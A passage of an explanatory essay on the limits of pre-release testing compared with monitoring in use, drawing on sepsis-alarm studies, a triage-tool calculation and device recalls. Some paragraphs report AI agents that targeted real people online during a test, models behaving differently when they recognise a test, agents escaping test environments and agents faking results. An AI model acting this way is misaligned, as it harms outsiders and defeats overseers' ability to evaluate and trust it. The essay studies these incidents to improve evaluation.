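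Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so they had not escaped from anything. Ten runs in 122 is therefore not an estimate of how often a customer's agent would do this. The runs also covered seven models, and some agents left behind material that later agents could reuse, so the runs were not independent trials of one system. But the incident revealed something that closed tests had not, because an agent without an internet connection can't act against real people, however many times it is run.

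Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of good conduct in use. In this case, the institute doesn't know how far the most active model recognised that the people it targeted were real.

Both incidents happened during tests, which is a point in favour of testing before release. The tests found the problem because their conditions were closer to real use, with many agents at once or a live internet connection. That realism also put outsiders at risk. An agent acting on the live internet can affect other people, unlike a sepsis model, which can run silently on real patients without affecting them. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Developers therefore need evidence that a realistic test is safe to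 run, in addition to the test's results.

### When tests were right, and what waiting costs

Tests before release have also predicted performance fairly well, as with Epic's second version. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes another example, an alert for emergency departments. Its developers decided in advance that it should catch 80% of cases with a false-positive rate of about 7.2%. On new patients it caught 76%, with a false-positive rate below the target. The team had reason to be careful, because it had overestimated an earlier tool, and an early version of its process for triage nurses had produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it.

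Both successes came after a failure had shown the developers what to measure. In both cases, the later results also came from hospitals like those the developers had set the model up for. This similarity may explain more of the success than the size of the tests does.

Waiting for evidence from use can do harm when the new system is better. At all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, the second version of Epic's sepsis alarm outperformed the first on every measure. When both were set to catch 60% of cases, the old version wrongly alerted staff to between 6 and 13 patients for each one with sepsis, and the new version to between 3 and 7. Yet more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, three years after the new one came out. They may have had reasons other than waiting for evidence, such as the work of tuning the new version. But any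 hospital that waited for a large independent study would have kept the old version until February 2026.

Whether the hospital should wait to adopt the triage tool depends on how quickly it would notice that the tool was missing more emergencies than its nurses do. Suppose it sees 1,000 emergencies a year and its nurses miss 20 of them. The tool has a four-in-five chance of reducing this to 10 and a one-in-five chance of raising it to 100. Over a year, adopting the tool would prevent an expected 8 misses and add an expected 16, so the hospital should wait. If it would detect a bad tool and switch it off within three months, the expected number of added misses falls to 4, and adopting the tool becomes the better choice.

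Three months should be long enough to detect a bad tool, since it would miss about 25 emergencies where the nurses would have missed 5. But monitoring works only if someone follows up the patients the tool did not flag. It also works badly for a harm too severe to allow even once, because it can only limit how often the harm is repeated.

If every hospital waits for others to try a tool, nobody will have evidence from use. A few hospitals with good monitoring could adopt it first and publish their results, ideally with some compensation for the risk.

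### Forecasts that monitoring can check

People could settle much of this dispute by writing down what they expect before release and comparing it with what happens. Suppose the suppliers of 100 tools each publish a range they are 90% sure will contain their tool's miss rate at a particular hospital. After a year of monitoring, about 90 of the ranges should contain the true rate, give or take three. If 88 did, buyers could rely on such forecasts much more. If only 60 did, suppliers' tests would be making them too confident, and researchers could work out how much wider the ranges should be.

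If Epic had offered the 0.83 to 0.86 range for its second version as a forecast, the result from only one of the four health systems in the table would have fallen inside it. Two did better and one did slightly worse. The range came from three test sites and was too narrow, even though the model performed as well as Epic had suggested. Each forecast would also have to specify how to calculate the result, because a supplier could otherwise choose between figures as different as the 0.86 and 0.62 from Boston.

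*PROACTIVE-AI* presents a tool that scores each medical device's recall risk at the time of clearance. The number of patients in clinical trials affects the score most. The tool's developers see this as support for the link that Lee and colleagues found between recalls and missing validation, but they built the tool from Lee and colleagues' data, so the agreement is not independent evidence. A real test of the tool would use recalls of devices cleared after it was finished.

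A developer could forecast how many unauthorised actions its monitors will find in a million AI agent tasks. To check the forecast, someone would have to count the tasks as well as the incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Without knowing how many tasks those agents attempted, outsiders can't calculate the incident rate or tell whether it is rising.
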